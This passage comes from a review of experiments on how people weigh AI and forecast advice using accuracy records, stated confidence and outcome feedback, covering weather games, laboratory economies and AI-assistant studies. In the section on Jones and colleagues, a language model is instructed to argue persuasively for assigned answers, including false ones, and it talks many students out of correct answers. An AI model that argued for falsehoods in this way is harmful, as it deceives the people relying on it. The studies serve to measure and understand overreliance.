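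More importantly, the AI was right much less often when a student's first answer differed from its own. Cohen and colleagues stopped each half once a student had four such disagreements, and they analysed 206 of them. Their percentages imply that the AI was right in about 108, or 52%. Students got 50% right and would have got 52% by always adopting the AI's answer, so they had little to gain from relying on it more.

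This would be a problem for any stated accuracy, because people need advice most when they disagree with it. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a person is right 70% of the time on questions with two options, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 38% of the questions. The AI will be right in only 63% of those disagreements. Following it is still the better choice, but the 80% figure overstates how likely it is to be right when the two disagree.

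When the students disagreed with the AI and it was right, they adopted its answer 65% of the time. When it was wrong, they found the correct answer 34% of the time, so they adopted the AI's answer at most 66% of the time. As with the meals, they may have followed wrong advice about as often as right advice.

### Less trust or better choices

A warning that only makes people more cautious would lead them to accept less of an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. *Adjust for Trust*, by Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), includes an experiment in which doctors diagnosed patients with the help of a simulated AI and rated their trust in it after every case. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they adopted its wrong diagnoses 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. But they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low,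 compared with 40% otherwise. Trust wasn't randomised, so other differences between these cases may explain part of the pattern. It still suggests that lowering trust with a warning will prevent some errors and cause others.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people read about the risks of using chatbots for health information. The warnings lowered their trust, especially when the risks concerned health, but didn't make them more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust without becoming more confident. General risk information seems to give people little idea of what to do with a particular answer. The results don't prove that the warnings failed, though, because people can choose well without feeling confident.

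Accuracy on similar cases is more specific. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, 272 Americans judged whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts about them. A control group worked without AI. The others saw the predictions of an AI that was right 80% of the time, in one of four versions:

- the prediction alone;
- the prediction, after reading that the AI was 80% accurate;
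- the prediction with the AI's confidence in it;
- the prediction with the AI's accuracy for similar people, next to its overall accuracy.

Behzad and colleagues report that every kind of information about the AI's performance improved people's decisions. The general statement about performance could have done this by persuading people to follow an AI that was better than they were. Showing the AI's confidence, or its accuracy on similar cases, also helped people tell when to trust a prediction, and accuracy on similar cases seemed to work slightly better. This fits the earlier argument that a record helps people pick out wrong claims only if it differs from claim to claim.

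The advantage is probably modest. The AI made eight errors in the 40 paid decisions, and the researchers chose the cases so that the confidence or similar-case figure was below 80% for only four of these errors and misleadingly high for the other four. Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, including ten practice ones, so even those who saw only the predictions could estimate the AI's accuracy. Stating the AI's record might matter more to people who never get such feedback.

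Confidence can also fail to help. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students answered LSAT questions with an AI that got about six in ten right.

| What students saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

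Overall accuracy was about the same with the probabilities (47.0%) as with the answer alone (48.5%). The AI often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers, so students couldn't use them to find its mistakes. The explanations improved the results in both columns. Still, explanations aren't a safe substitute for a record, because on the visual puzzles people who saw them corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences there weren't significant.

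### Teaching people where an AI fails

A record of errors can also be a rule, such as "don't use this system for linear equations". In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues generated such rules automatically and taught them to users. The users became more accurate at classifying images with an AI's help, but not at answering exam questions with a language model.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They judge a rule by two numbers:

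coverage = the model's errors in the category / all of its errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the category / right answers in the category

A rule with low coverage doesn't warn people about most errors, and one with a low error ratio leads them to reject many right answers to avoid a few wrong ones. Stringham and colleagues considered a category worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, only one category met this standard for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. That category contained 11.2% of the model's errors, so someone who learned the rule perfectly would still have no warning about the other 88.8%.

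The older GPT-3.5 had five such categories, which contained 37.6% of its errors. On a different set of mathematics questions, every subject qualified, so users could learn only to avoid the model for mathematics. As models improve, their remaining errors may become harder to summarise in a few rules, and users will have to learn new rules for each model.

Most of the automatic methods also had trouble finding the categories that Stringham and colleagues already knew about. The method Mozannar and colleagues used was among the weaker ones, so their users may have learned poor rules.

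In a user study, Stringham and colleagues found that teaching helped people predict when the model would fail but didn't make people and the model more accurate together. Someone may know that the model is likely to get a question wrong and still have no better answer.

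## Experiments in which people meet weather and inflation forecast errors one by one

Most of the experiments so far gave people a record to read. In the weather and inflation games below, participants see a forecast, act on it and learn the outcome, dozens of times in a row, so they find out from experience how accurate the forecaster is. Researchers have used these games to study how repeated errors affect trust, and whether stating a probability with each forecast limits the loss of trust.

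### Salting roads with a poor forecast

The best-known of these games comes from Susan Joslyn's psychology lab at the University of Washington. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, had students manage a road-maintenance company through an imaginary winter. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the game in detail. On each of 120 nights, a student saw a forecast of the low temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 of the company's money on salt. If the student didn't salt and the temperature fell to 32°F or below, the company paid a $6,000 penalty. The student then learned the actual temperature. Someone who played well could earn about $5 to $10 in real money.

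In the game, students decided whether to salt, which pays off in the long run whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six (about 17%). One group saw only the temperature forecast. Two others also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group saw a computer's advice on whether to salt. The forecast temperatures were the same in both halves of the game, but the forecasts missed by an average of 3.3°F in one half and 6.5°F in the other.

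Larger errors were a reason to salt more often. If errors are normally distributed, a forecast of 37°F with an average error of 3.3°F implies an 11% chance of freezing, which is too low for salting to be worth the money. With an average error of 6.5°F, the chance rises to 27%, and salting is worth the money. In the half with large errors, the best policy was to salt every night.

Students without probabilities did the opposite. On 22 forecasts for which salting was the right choice in both halves, they salted 63% of the time when errors were small and 58% when errors were large, while students with probabilities salted 64% and 72% of the time. The table shows each group's expected extra cost per night compared with the best policy, and its trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

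| What students saw with the temperature | Extra cost, small errors | Extra cost, large errors | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Computer's advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Chance of freezing, as a percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Chance of freezing, as days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Large errors worsened all students' decisions, but less so for students who saw a probability. The average stated chance of freezing was 25% in the half with small errors and 36% in the half with large ones. Those students could respond correctly just by reading the new number, so the result doesn't show that they forgave the errors. One drawback of the probabilities was that when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw it salted less often than those who didn't, perhaps because a risk of one in five sounds small.

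In LeClerc's analysis, trust was higher with probabilities and lower with large errors, but the loss of trust from large errors didn't differ significantly between the groups with and without probabilities. Later papers from the laboratory say the probabilities also protected trust from forecast errors, but this analysis doesn't clearly support that.

The table also covers only the 150 students who saw the small errors first. Among the 134 who saw the large errors first, the probabilities made no significant difference to decisions or trust. These students rated their trust at 2.02 in the half with large errors and at 2.36 in the half with small errors. The students who saw the small errors first rated their trust in those same forecasts at 2.86. Their trust then fell to about 2.02 in the half with large errors, judging by their overall average. Seeing large errors first therefore lowered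 trust in the later, more accurate forecasts, but seeing small errors first did not visibly raise trust in the later, less accurate ones.

LeClerc's conclusion that lost trust "could not be regained" is too strong, since about 40% of the difference came back. Some of the remaining gap may be due to fatigue or to students running out of money in the game. In McMahon and Rholes's experiment, by contrast, people relied on the improving central bank nearly as much as on one that had always been accurate. Those participants could see the improvement on a chart, whereas nobody told the students that the forecasts had become twice as accurate.

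### False alarms and missed freezes

The students who received the computer's advice followed it for only three nights on average before abandoning it. In the half with small errors, the computer recommended salting on 42 of 60 nights, but the temperature stayed above freezing on 25 of those 42, so its advice to salt usually looked wrong even though it was correct given the costs.

In 2015 the laboratory published a further experiment that tested two remedies for this problem: issuing fewer warnings and adding the chance of freezing to the advice. LeClerc recruited 388 students and analysed 354. They played for 60 nights with a penalty of $5,000, which made salting worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Depending on the group, the computer recommended salting when the chance was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Temperatures fell below freezing on 18 nights. Trust was measured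 on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Computer recommends salting from | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Starting from the correct threshold of 20%, LeClerc found that showing the probability improved decisions more than raising the threshold to 30%. Adding the probability cut the expected cost of a night's decision from $1,050 to $991, compared with $920 for perfect play, and made students follow the advice more. Raising the threshold had no significant effect on either.

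The evidence on trust is weaker. Trust rose by 0.41 points with the probability (p = 0.09) and by 0.27 with the higher threshold (not significant). With fewer than 45 students in each group, the difference between the two increases could easily be chance. Across all the groups that received advice, probabilities raised trust significantly, from 2.49 to 2.74. But trust was also higher in the groups with the fewest false alarms (2.76) than in those with the most (2.33), so saying that probabilities protect trust and fewer false alarms don't would be an overstatement.

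Higher trust also did not always mean greater reliance. Students trusted the computer most when it recommended salting only if the chance of freezing was at least 40%, yet they followed its advice no more often than students without advice happened to make the same choices. LeClerc suggests that the missed freezes may have discouraged them from following it. Reporting only the false-alarm rate would make this version of the computer look like the best of the four, although it failed to warn of 11 of the 18 freezes. A false alarm in this game costs far less than an unnecessary evacuation, so the results may not apply to real warnings.

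### When the forecaster changes the forecast

Forecasters often worry that the public will lose trust if they revise a forecast, even when the new one is more accurate. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, tested this with students who advised schools on closing for snow. The students saw one forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, both for Wednesday, then learned how much snow fell. They were supposed to recommend closing if they expected six inches or more. The table gives their average trust, on a scale from 1 to 6, after they knew the outcome.

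| Experiment | Students analysed | Forecast unchanged | Forecast revised | Final forecast right | Final forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 3.21 | 3.07 | 3.35 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 162 | 3.32 | 3.12 | 3.42 | 3.03 |
| 3 | 158 | 3.40 | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.00 |

Revising a forecast lowered people's trust, but getting it wrong lowered trust more. This matters when a forecaster gets better information and must either revise the forecast or keep one that is probably wrong. In the first two experiments, students trusted revised forecasts that proved right more than unchanged forecasts that proved wrong. In the third, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

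The school-closure experiment in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, published in 2023, used more realistic forecasts. Burgeno and Joslyn took them from records of a snowstorm that hit the eastern United States in February 2017 and made small changes. The 398 students each made 130 decisions, and half of them also saw the probability of six inches or more of snow.

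Each extra inch of error in the final forecast raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%. Including a probability in the forecast lowered those odds by 20%, although the average rating rose only from 3.82 to 3.99. It also slightly reduced the effect of errors. A five-inch miss multiplied the odds of a lower rating by about 2.2 without a probability and by 1.8 with one.

Revisions now raised trust instead of lowering it. Each inch of revision reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 7%, and by more among students who saw probabilities. Burgeno (2022), in *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust*, offers two explanations. The first is that most revisions were upward and the snowfall then came in even higher, confirming the trend. Burgeno reports this for 72% of the upward revisions, but the count given (46 of 62) doesn't match the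 40 upward revisions listed elsewhere in the dissertation. The second is that students took a revision as a sign of uncertainty, which made a later miss seem less wrong.

The second explanation alone can't account for the reversal, because students in the first of the 2020 experiments also expected a wider range of outcomes after a revision, but their trust still fell.

A more likely reason is that the revisions differed. In 2020, half of the revisions in the first two experiments and all of those in the third crossed the six-inch line, so the forecaster in effect changed its recommendation on closure from one day to the next. Trust fell most in the third experiment. In 2023, only about a third of the revisions crossed the line. The 2020 experiments also attributed each run of forecasts to a named provider that either always revised or never did, which may have made some providers look unreliable.

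The 2023 finding is also only a correlation across forecasts, because Burgeno and Joslyn randomised who saw probabilities but not which forecasts changed. Larger revisions tended to go with a higher probability of heavy snow (r = 0.67). The students rated how much they trusted a forecast to help them decide, and a forecast of heavy snow makes the decision easy. This could have raised their ratings even if the revision itself had no effect.

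Institutions that display successive versions of a forecast, such as the Federal Reserve, can learn more from the results on how people use revisions than from those on trust. In every experiment, students based their own estimates almost entirely on the latest forecast. In 2023, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their estimates by 0.87 inches, compared with 0.08 for an extra inch in Monday's. Each inch of revision also widened the range of snowfall they thought possible by 0.6 inches. Showing an old forecast therefore seems unlikely to mislead people about the current one, and it may give them a better sense of how uncertain the current one is.

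A chart of many vintages could still have effects that don't appear when people see only two snow forecasts. After seeing the Fed's projections for 2026 inflation rise, for example, a reader might expect the next revision to be upward too. That would be a mistake if the Fed had already taken all available information into account.

### Laboratory economies

Economists have built similar games around central banks, with the main difference that participants' expectations affect what happens, so a bank's projection can come true partly because people believe it. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020), in *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, ran 24 small economies with seven students in each. Over two runs of 30 periods, the students forecast the next period's inflation and output gap (how far production is above or below its normal level). A computer calculated the current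 state of each economy from its group's median forecasts and random shocks.

Six of the economies had no projections. In another six, the central bank published projections of interest rates, from which students had to infer inflation. The rest received projections of inflation and output. In six of these economies, the projections assumed that people form expectations rationally, and in six they were "adaptive", assuming that people partly extrapolate from the previous period. Students could see past projections and outcomes plotted on their screens. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen counted a projection as used if a student's forecast came within 5 basis points of it.

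| Projection | Average miss on inflation (basis points) | Inflation forecasts that matched it | Use for inflation after larger misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | 33 | 13% | Fell |
| Inflation and output, rational | 24 | 38% | No significant change |
| Inflation and output, adaptive | 56 | 42–45% | Fell |

These results don't establish that people lose more trust after errors when a projection is hard to understand. That might be true of the interest-rate projections, but students hardly used them. With those projections, 13% of inflation forecasts fell within 5 basis points of the rational solution, compared with 11% by coincidence in the economies without projections. The adaptive projections also lost credibility, even though they were as easy to read as the rational ones.

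The rational projections missed inflation by less than half as much as the adaptive ones, so a simpler explanation is that students had less reason to abandon them. The estimated effect of each basis point of error was also half as large for the rational projections, but Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen don't report testing whether the two effects differ.

Many students adopted the adaptive projections despite their errors, copying them for inflation at least as often as the rational ones. These students' own typical inflation errors were about 45 to 49 basis points, compared with about 29 in the economies without projections. Misses reduced students' reliance on the projections from one period to the next, but not enough to stop them from following inaccurate ones.

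In *The Stabilizing Effects of Publishing Strategic Central Bank Projections*, Ahrens, Lustenhouwer and Tettamanzi (2023) made the student in each group who had done best in the first eight periods the central bank's forecaster. This student could publish projections that were deliberately too high or too low to steer inflation towards the bank's target. The other students gave the projections a lot of weight, which made the economy more stable and reduced the risk of a deflationary spiral. Projections that were pure noise had no stabilising effect. Credibility mattered, but it was not best for the bank to stop steering expectations altogether in order to be perfectly credible. Unlike a snow forecast, a central bank's projection may therefore serve its purpose even when it adds to the bank's record of errors.

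Ahrens and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rholes and Petersen (2021) in which a single-number projection brought people's expectations closer together than one that also showed its uncertainty. This doesn't contradict the weather results, because a road manager wants to know the chance of freezing, while a central bank may want everyone to expect the same inflation rate.

### Less wrong, more honest or more useful

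Joslyn's laboratory gives two reasons why probabilities might protect trust. The first is that they show the forecaster had allowed for other outcomes, which makes a miss seem less wrong. If a forecaster predicts 4 inches of snow and 7 inches fall, someone who also saw a 30% chance of six inches or more will think the forecast less wrong than someone who saw only the "4". In *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) suggested that a range can similarly make a forecast seem more correct if the outcome falls inside it. The second reason is that people already know that forecasts are uncertain, so a forecaster who admits it seems more honest from the start.

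If probabilities raise trust by making misses seem less wrong, they should help most after large misses. There was no significant sign of this in trust ratings in the road-salting game, and only a small effect in the 2023 snow experiment. If probabilities instead raise trust by making the forecaster seem honest, they should do so before anyone knows the outcome. In the snow experiment, they lowered the odds of a lower trust rating by 35% before students learned the outcome and by 20% afterwards. This favours the honesty explanation, but not decisively, because the students had already seen the outcomes of earlier forecasts. Ratings of the first forecast would be a better test.

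Other results don't fit the honesty explanation so well. In a second road-salting experiment, with 164 students in the analysis, LeClerc told some of the students who received the computer's advice that they would sometimes salt on nights when it didn't freeze, and that this was acceptable because it would be worthwhile in the long run. Despite this honest warning about false alarms, their trust was no higher than that of students who received the advice alone (2.37 against 2.40). In the first of the 2020 snow experiments, showing half of the students probabilities between 30% and 60% had no significant effect on trust either. Six inches or more of snow fell half the time whatever the stated probability, so the probabilities were no help in deciding when to close.

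A third possibility is that students gave higher ratings to forecasts that were more useful. They were rating how much they trusted a forecast to help them decide, and the probability was for the event their decision depended on, a freeze or six inches of snow. This would explain why ratings rose before the outcome was known, and why a general warning and uninformative probabilities didn't help. Researchers could test this explanation by showing some people a probability that is just as accurate and honest but irrelevant to the decision, such as the chance of 15 inches of snow.

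### Students, short games and no summary of the errors

Nearly all the participants in the weather experiments were psychology students aged about 19, and the laboratory economies also used students. These students were probably more comfortable with percentages than the general public. Grounds (2016) notes in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* that it is unclear whether everyone can benefit equally from probabilistic forecasts.

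The games also compress years of experience into a single session. A student might make 130 decisions about snow and learn the outcome of each within moments, while a real school official might face a few such decisions each winter. Frequent feedback makes a forecaster's errors easier to notice, and rating trust repeatedly may encourage people to react to every miss. In ordinary life, people might forget small misses and remember a single bad one for years, and these experiments can't measure how much that matters.

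None of these designs puts a summary of past errors next to a new forecast. The laboratory economies come closest, with past projections and outcomes on the screen, but every group that received projections saw this history, so nobody can tell whether displaying it made a difference. The road-salting game could easily test this by showing one group "37°F" and another "37°F; these forecasts have missed by 6.5°F on average". The second group could work out that salting is worthwhile, but students who took the record only as a reason to distrust the forecast might salt even less.

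## Experiments in which people learn an AI system's record through use

The students in the road-salting game learned the temperature after every night, so they always knew how far off the forecast had been. People who ask an AI system for advice often never find out whether it was right. Jones and colleagues studied how much such feedback matters in four experiments with an AI assistant whose accuracy they controlled.

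### Five conversations with a persuasive assistant

Participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at an American university. Each answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of these questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims. The first four conversations established the model's record as good, mixed or bad. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the student, and the researchers counted how many students switched to its answer.

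In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. In the third, which had 420 participants, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so every student who switched gave up a right answer. Jones and colleagues also decided at random who would receive feedback in the third experiment, whereas they had run the first two at different times.

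| Experiment | Feedback | Switched after four right claims | Switched after two right, two wrong | Switched after four wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students in conversations) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students in conversations) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Students who received feedback relied much more on the assistant that had been right. Without feedback, an assistant's record made no detectable difference to how much students relied on it. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that students preferred the unreliable assistant.

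Even with feedback, students reacted less than the evidence warranted. Someone who began with no idea of the assistant's accuracy and then saw it fail four times out of four should give its next claim a one in six chance of being right. With only two options, the other answer is then more likely to be correct. Yet 61% of these students in the first experiment adopted the assistant's answer, when about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. In a survey after the fifth conversation, they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but by then they had also learned whether its last answer was right.

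The assistant's arguments were probably part of the reason some students kept following its advice. The other students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. After four wrong hints and feedback on each, 6% of them followed the fifth, compared with 21% of those who had talked to the assistant.

Students without feedback still noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when right and 48% when wrong. They rejected about half of its false claims but were no warier of it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need someone else to confirm an error before they hold it against the adviser.

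### Reliance that starts high

In the fourth experiment, when the AI disagreed with participants in their first conversation, before they knew anything about its record, they switched to its answer 83% of the time. They switched 90% of the time after it had made four right claims, which isn't a significant increase, and 55% of the time after two right and two wrong claims. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. This fits the earlier argument that a record changes reliance only if it differs from what people already believed.

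The third experiment complicates that conclusion. After four right claims, 67% of students with feedback switched, compared with 38% of those without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Reliance was already close to 90% in the first two experiments, so a good record could hardly raise it, but confirmed successes had more room to make a difference when students had a firm answer of their own. The fourth experiment is also less clear than it looks, because the assistant was right more often in the first conversations than in the last ones. In a comparison that allows for this, a good record raised reliance from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041), though another version of the comparison gave a weaker result (p = 0.098).

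In the third experiment, learning that the assistant had a good record led more students to abandon a correct answer. This is partly due to the design, because an assistant that has been right four times will usually be right the fifth time too. But students couldn't tell from the record which claim was wrong, just as they couldn't have from a stated average. The first experiment, in which the fifth claim was right for about half of the students, is consistent with this. Students switched to false answers 82% of the time and to true ones 76% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

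### Human advisers

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 American adults online and had some of them play the adviser. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. The table shows how often people switched in the last conversation.

| Adviser | Right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two of four |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

The AI's record mattered much more than the human adviser's. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed from the start, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time.

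This doesn't show that people ignore the record of a human expert. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Someone who hears a bad argument for a right answer may reasonably doubt that the adviser knows much, whatever the feedback showed. A fairer comparison would use human advisers who understood the questions.

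In all four experiments, participants had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing for being right. The assistant was also trying to mislead them whenever it was wrong. An AI's unintentional mistakes might be easier to catch, or its users might be less on their guard.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

Jones and colleagues' participants could learn only how often the assistant was right. If an AI also states its confidence, people can learn which of its claims to believe. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people recruited online. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second and saw the AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the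 only useful clue.

The AI was right half the time in every group, but the groups differed in how its confidence related to its accuracy:

| Group | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
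| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants in the overconfident group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong claims at first and 19% at the end. At the end they also accepted 92% of its right claims, so they had done more than become cautious. This is the clearest evidence so far that people can use an AI's record to reject its wrong claims.

The task was unusually favourable, however, because a participant who knew exactly how confidence related to accuracy could have judged 97% of the claims correctly. Some language models are almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and no amount of practice will let their users tell the two apart this well.

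The reversed group had to learn that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the group judged no more than 60% of the claims correctly, compared with fewer than 15% of participants in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers call this 44% non-learners, but by the end their estimated beliefs hardly depended on the AI's confidence. They had therefore learned to stop treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was right, but not to treat it as a sign that the AI was wrong.

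### A model of the learning, with one worked trial

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model in which people convert the AI's stated confidence into their own belief that it is right. The model uses log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, higher probabilities have positive log odds, and lower ones have negative log odds. The conversion is

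log odds of belief = b + w × log odds of stated confidence

Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers belief in every claim, and w is sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value. If w is 0, the person ignores the stated confidence, and if w is negative, the person believes a claim less when the AI is more confident.

After each trial, the person compares the belief with the outcome, which counts as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

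surprise = outcome − belief

new b = b + learning rate for b × surprise

new w = w + learning rate for w × surprise × log odds of stated confidence

The learning rates determine how strongly a person reacts, and they can differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong in a trial.

A typical member of the overconfident group might start with b = 0.62, the average Li and Steyvers report, and w = 0.55, which is within their reported range of 0.45 to 0.65. The AI makes a claim with 70% confidence, which has log odds of 0.85.

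1. The log odds of the person's belief are 0.62 + 0.55 × 0.85 = 1.09, which corresponds to a belief of 75%.
2. The AI turns out to be wrong, so the surprise is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75.
3. The group's average learning rate for b after a wrong claim is 0.46, so b falls to 0.62 − 0.46 × 0.75 = 0.28.
4. The learning rate for w after a wrong claim is only 0.05, so w falls slightly, to 0.55 − 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.52.

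The next time the AI states 70% confidence, the person's belief will be 67% instead of 75%. The error also lowers belief in claims the AI makes at other confidence levels. The table compares these beliefs with those implied by the group's averages after 50 trials (b = −1.9 and w of about 2.8), and with how often the AI was right.

| Stated confidence | Belief at the start | Belief after one wrong claim at 70% | Belief after 50 trials | AI actually right |
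|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 57% | 13% | Almost never |
| 70% | 75% | 67% | 62% | 26% |
| 90% | 86% | 80% | 99% | Almost always |

A single error makes the person doubt every claim more, including the 90% claims, which are nearly always right. The person learns to separate those claims from the rest only through further trials, which raise w. After 50 trials, this typical participant judges the highest and lowest claims well but still believes the 70% claims far too often.

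The model predicts about 75% of individual judgments, so it describes the learning reasonably well. Some of Li and Steyvers's explanations based on it are less convincing. They suggest that people in the overconfident group lost baseline trust quickly because confident mistakes are so informative. But the AI made very few such mistakes, as only about 1% of its wrong claims came with a stated confidence of 80% or more. They also found that learners in the reversed group had much higher learning rates for w than non-learners. This mostly restates how they had separated learners from non-learners, which was by how well people ended up doing.

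Participants got immediate feedback on the correct answer in every trial and never made their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or missing.

### Does better calibration change what people do?

Users wouldn't need to correct an AI's confidence themselves if its developer calibrated it first. Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibration changes people's decisions. In one experiment, 150 people saw a model's probability of rain and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people said how likely they were to approve loans, before and after seeing the model's probability that the borrower would repay. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

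Calibration reduced the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. It had no clear effect on people's trust or on how closely their decisions followed the predictions. People could hardly have noticed the improvement, because if a model is right about 80% of the time, the share of right predictions in 20 cases has a margin of error of about 18 points.

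Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the calibrated probabilities to allow for how people perceive them. According to prospect theory, a theory of decisions under risk, people treat a stated 90% more like 79%. The correction therefore makes the calibrated probabilities more extreme, showing 80% as about 94% and 20% as about 13%. People's decisions followed these more extreme probabilities more closely than the calibrated ones.

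Nizri and colleagues don't report whether this led to better decisions. A published record would also reveal the exaggeration, because events given a 94% chance would happen only about 80% of the time. A user who learned this could reasonably conclude that the system was overconfident and start discounting its figures, which would undo the correction.

Another group saw the same exaggerated probabilities, but the researchers chose the outcomes at random. This group gave the lowest trust ratings, and its decisions followed the predictions significantly less. Twenty outcomes were therefore enough for people to react to a worthless forecast, but not to a modest improvement in calibration.

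### Expert quiz players and their AI teammates

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people with more experience and a stronger reason to care about the answers. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI systems. The players chose their AI teammates before each round but knew them only by nicknames, so they had to learn from play which ones were good.

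On some questions, an AI teammate could answer without asking anyone, and a wrong answer lost the team points. Teams could prevent this by muting the AI for the rest of the game. They muted AIs less often when the AIs had recently been accurate, and eight of the nine teams scored more points per game by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active. Of the decisions to mute, 73% came later than the best possible time, 18% came earlier and 9% came at the right time.

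The late decisions are weak evidence of overreliance. Gor and colleagues worked out the best timing with full knowledge of every answer the AI was going to give, whereas a team has to see some errors before it has a reason to act. The early decisions were rarer but came almost ten questions too soon on average, so some teams may have overreacted to a few mistakes. (Gor and colleagues also write that the average decision came 3.4 questions too early, which is impossible if 73% came too late and the early ones were off by about ten.)

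On other questions, the players first agreed on their own answer and then saw the answers, confidence and explanations of two AIs. When the AIs disagreed, teams became better at choosing the right one, from 27% of the time to 75% over the tournament. Some of that gain may not be learning, because the early figure was unusually low compared with the roughly 50% expected from random picks, and the questions and AI teammates changed between rounds. Teams that relied on the AIs' stated confidence chose correctly only 52% of the time, little better than chance.

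These players saw each AI succeed and fail with points at stake, and could discuss it with their teammates. Gor and colleagues recommend that AI systems show users a running record of the system's successes and failures in each subject. The players had to rely on memory, so the tournaments can't show how much a written record would have helped.

### Could a displayed record replace missing feedback?

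If people can't count an assistant's errors themselves, someone else could check its answers to similar questions and show them the results. This might make up for the missing feedback, but Jones and colleagues didn't test it.

Using an AI without feedback may even make people more confident in it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip, with the option of AI advice from which the researchers had removed an important step. In a study of 200 people, those who asked for the advice included the missing step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for those who declined it. Those who took the advice still became more confident in the AI. Because they had chosen to ask for it, they may have differed from the others to begin with. In a second study, the researchers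 randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or no advice, and advice again raised confidence in the AI.

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) provides the closest evidence that a displayed record can help. Participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again, with help from a model. In the first experiment, participants never learned how accurate the model was. They relied on it more if it had agreed with them on questions where they felt confident. Such agreement is a poor test of the model's accuracy when the person and the model make the same mistakes.

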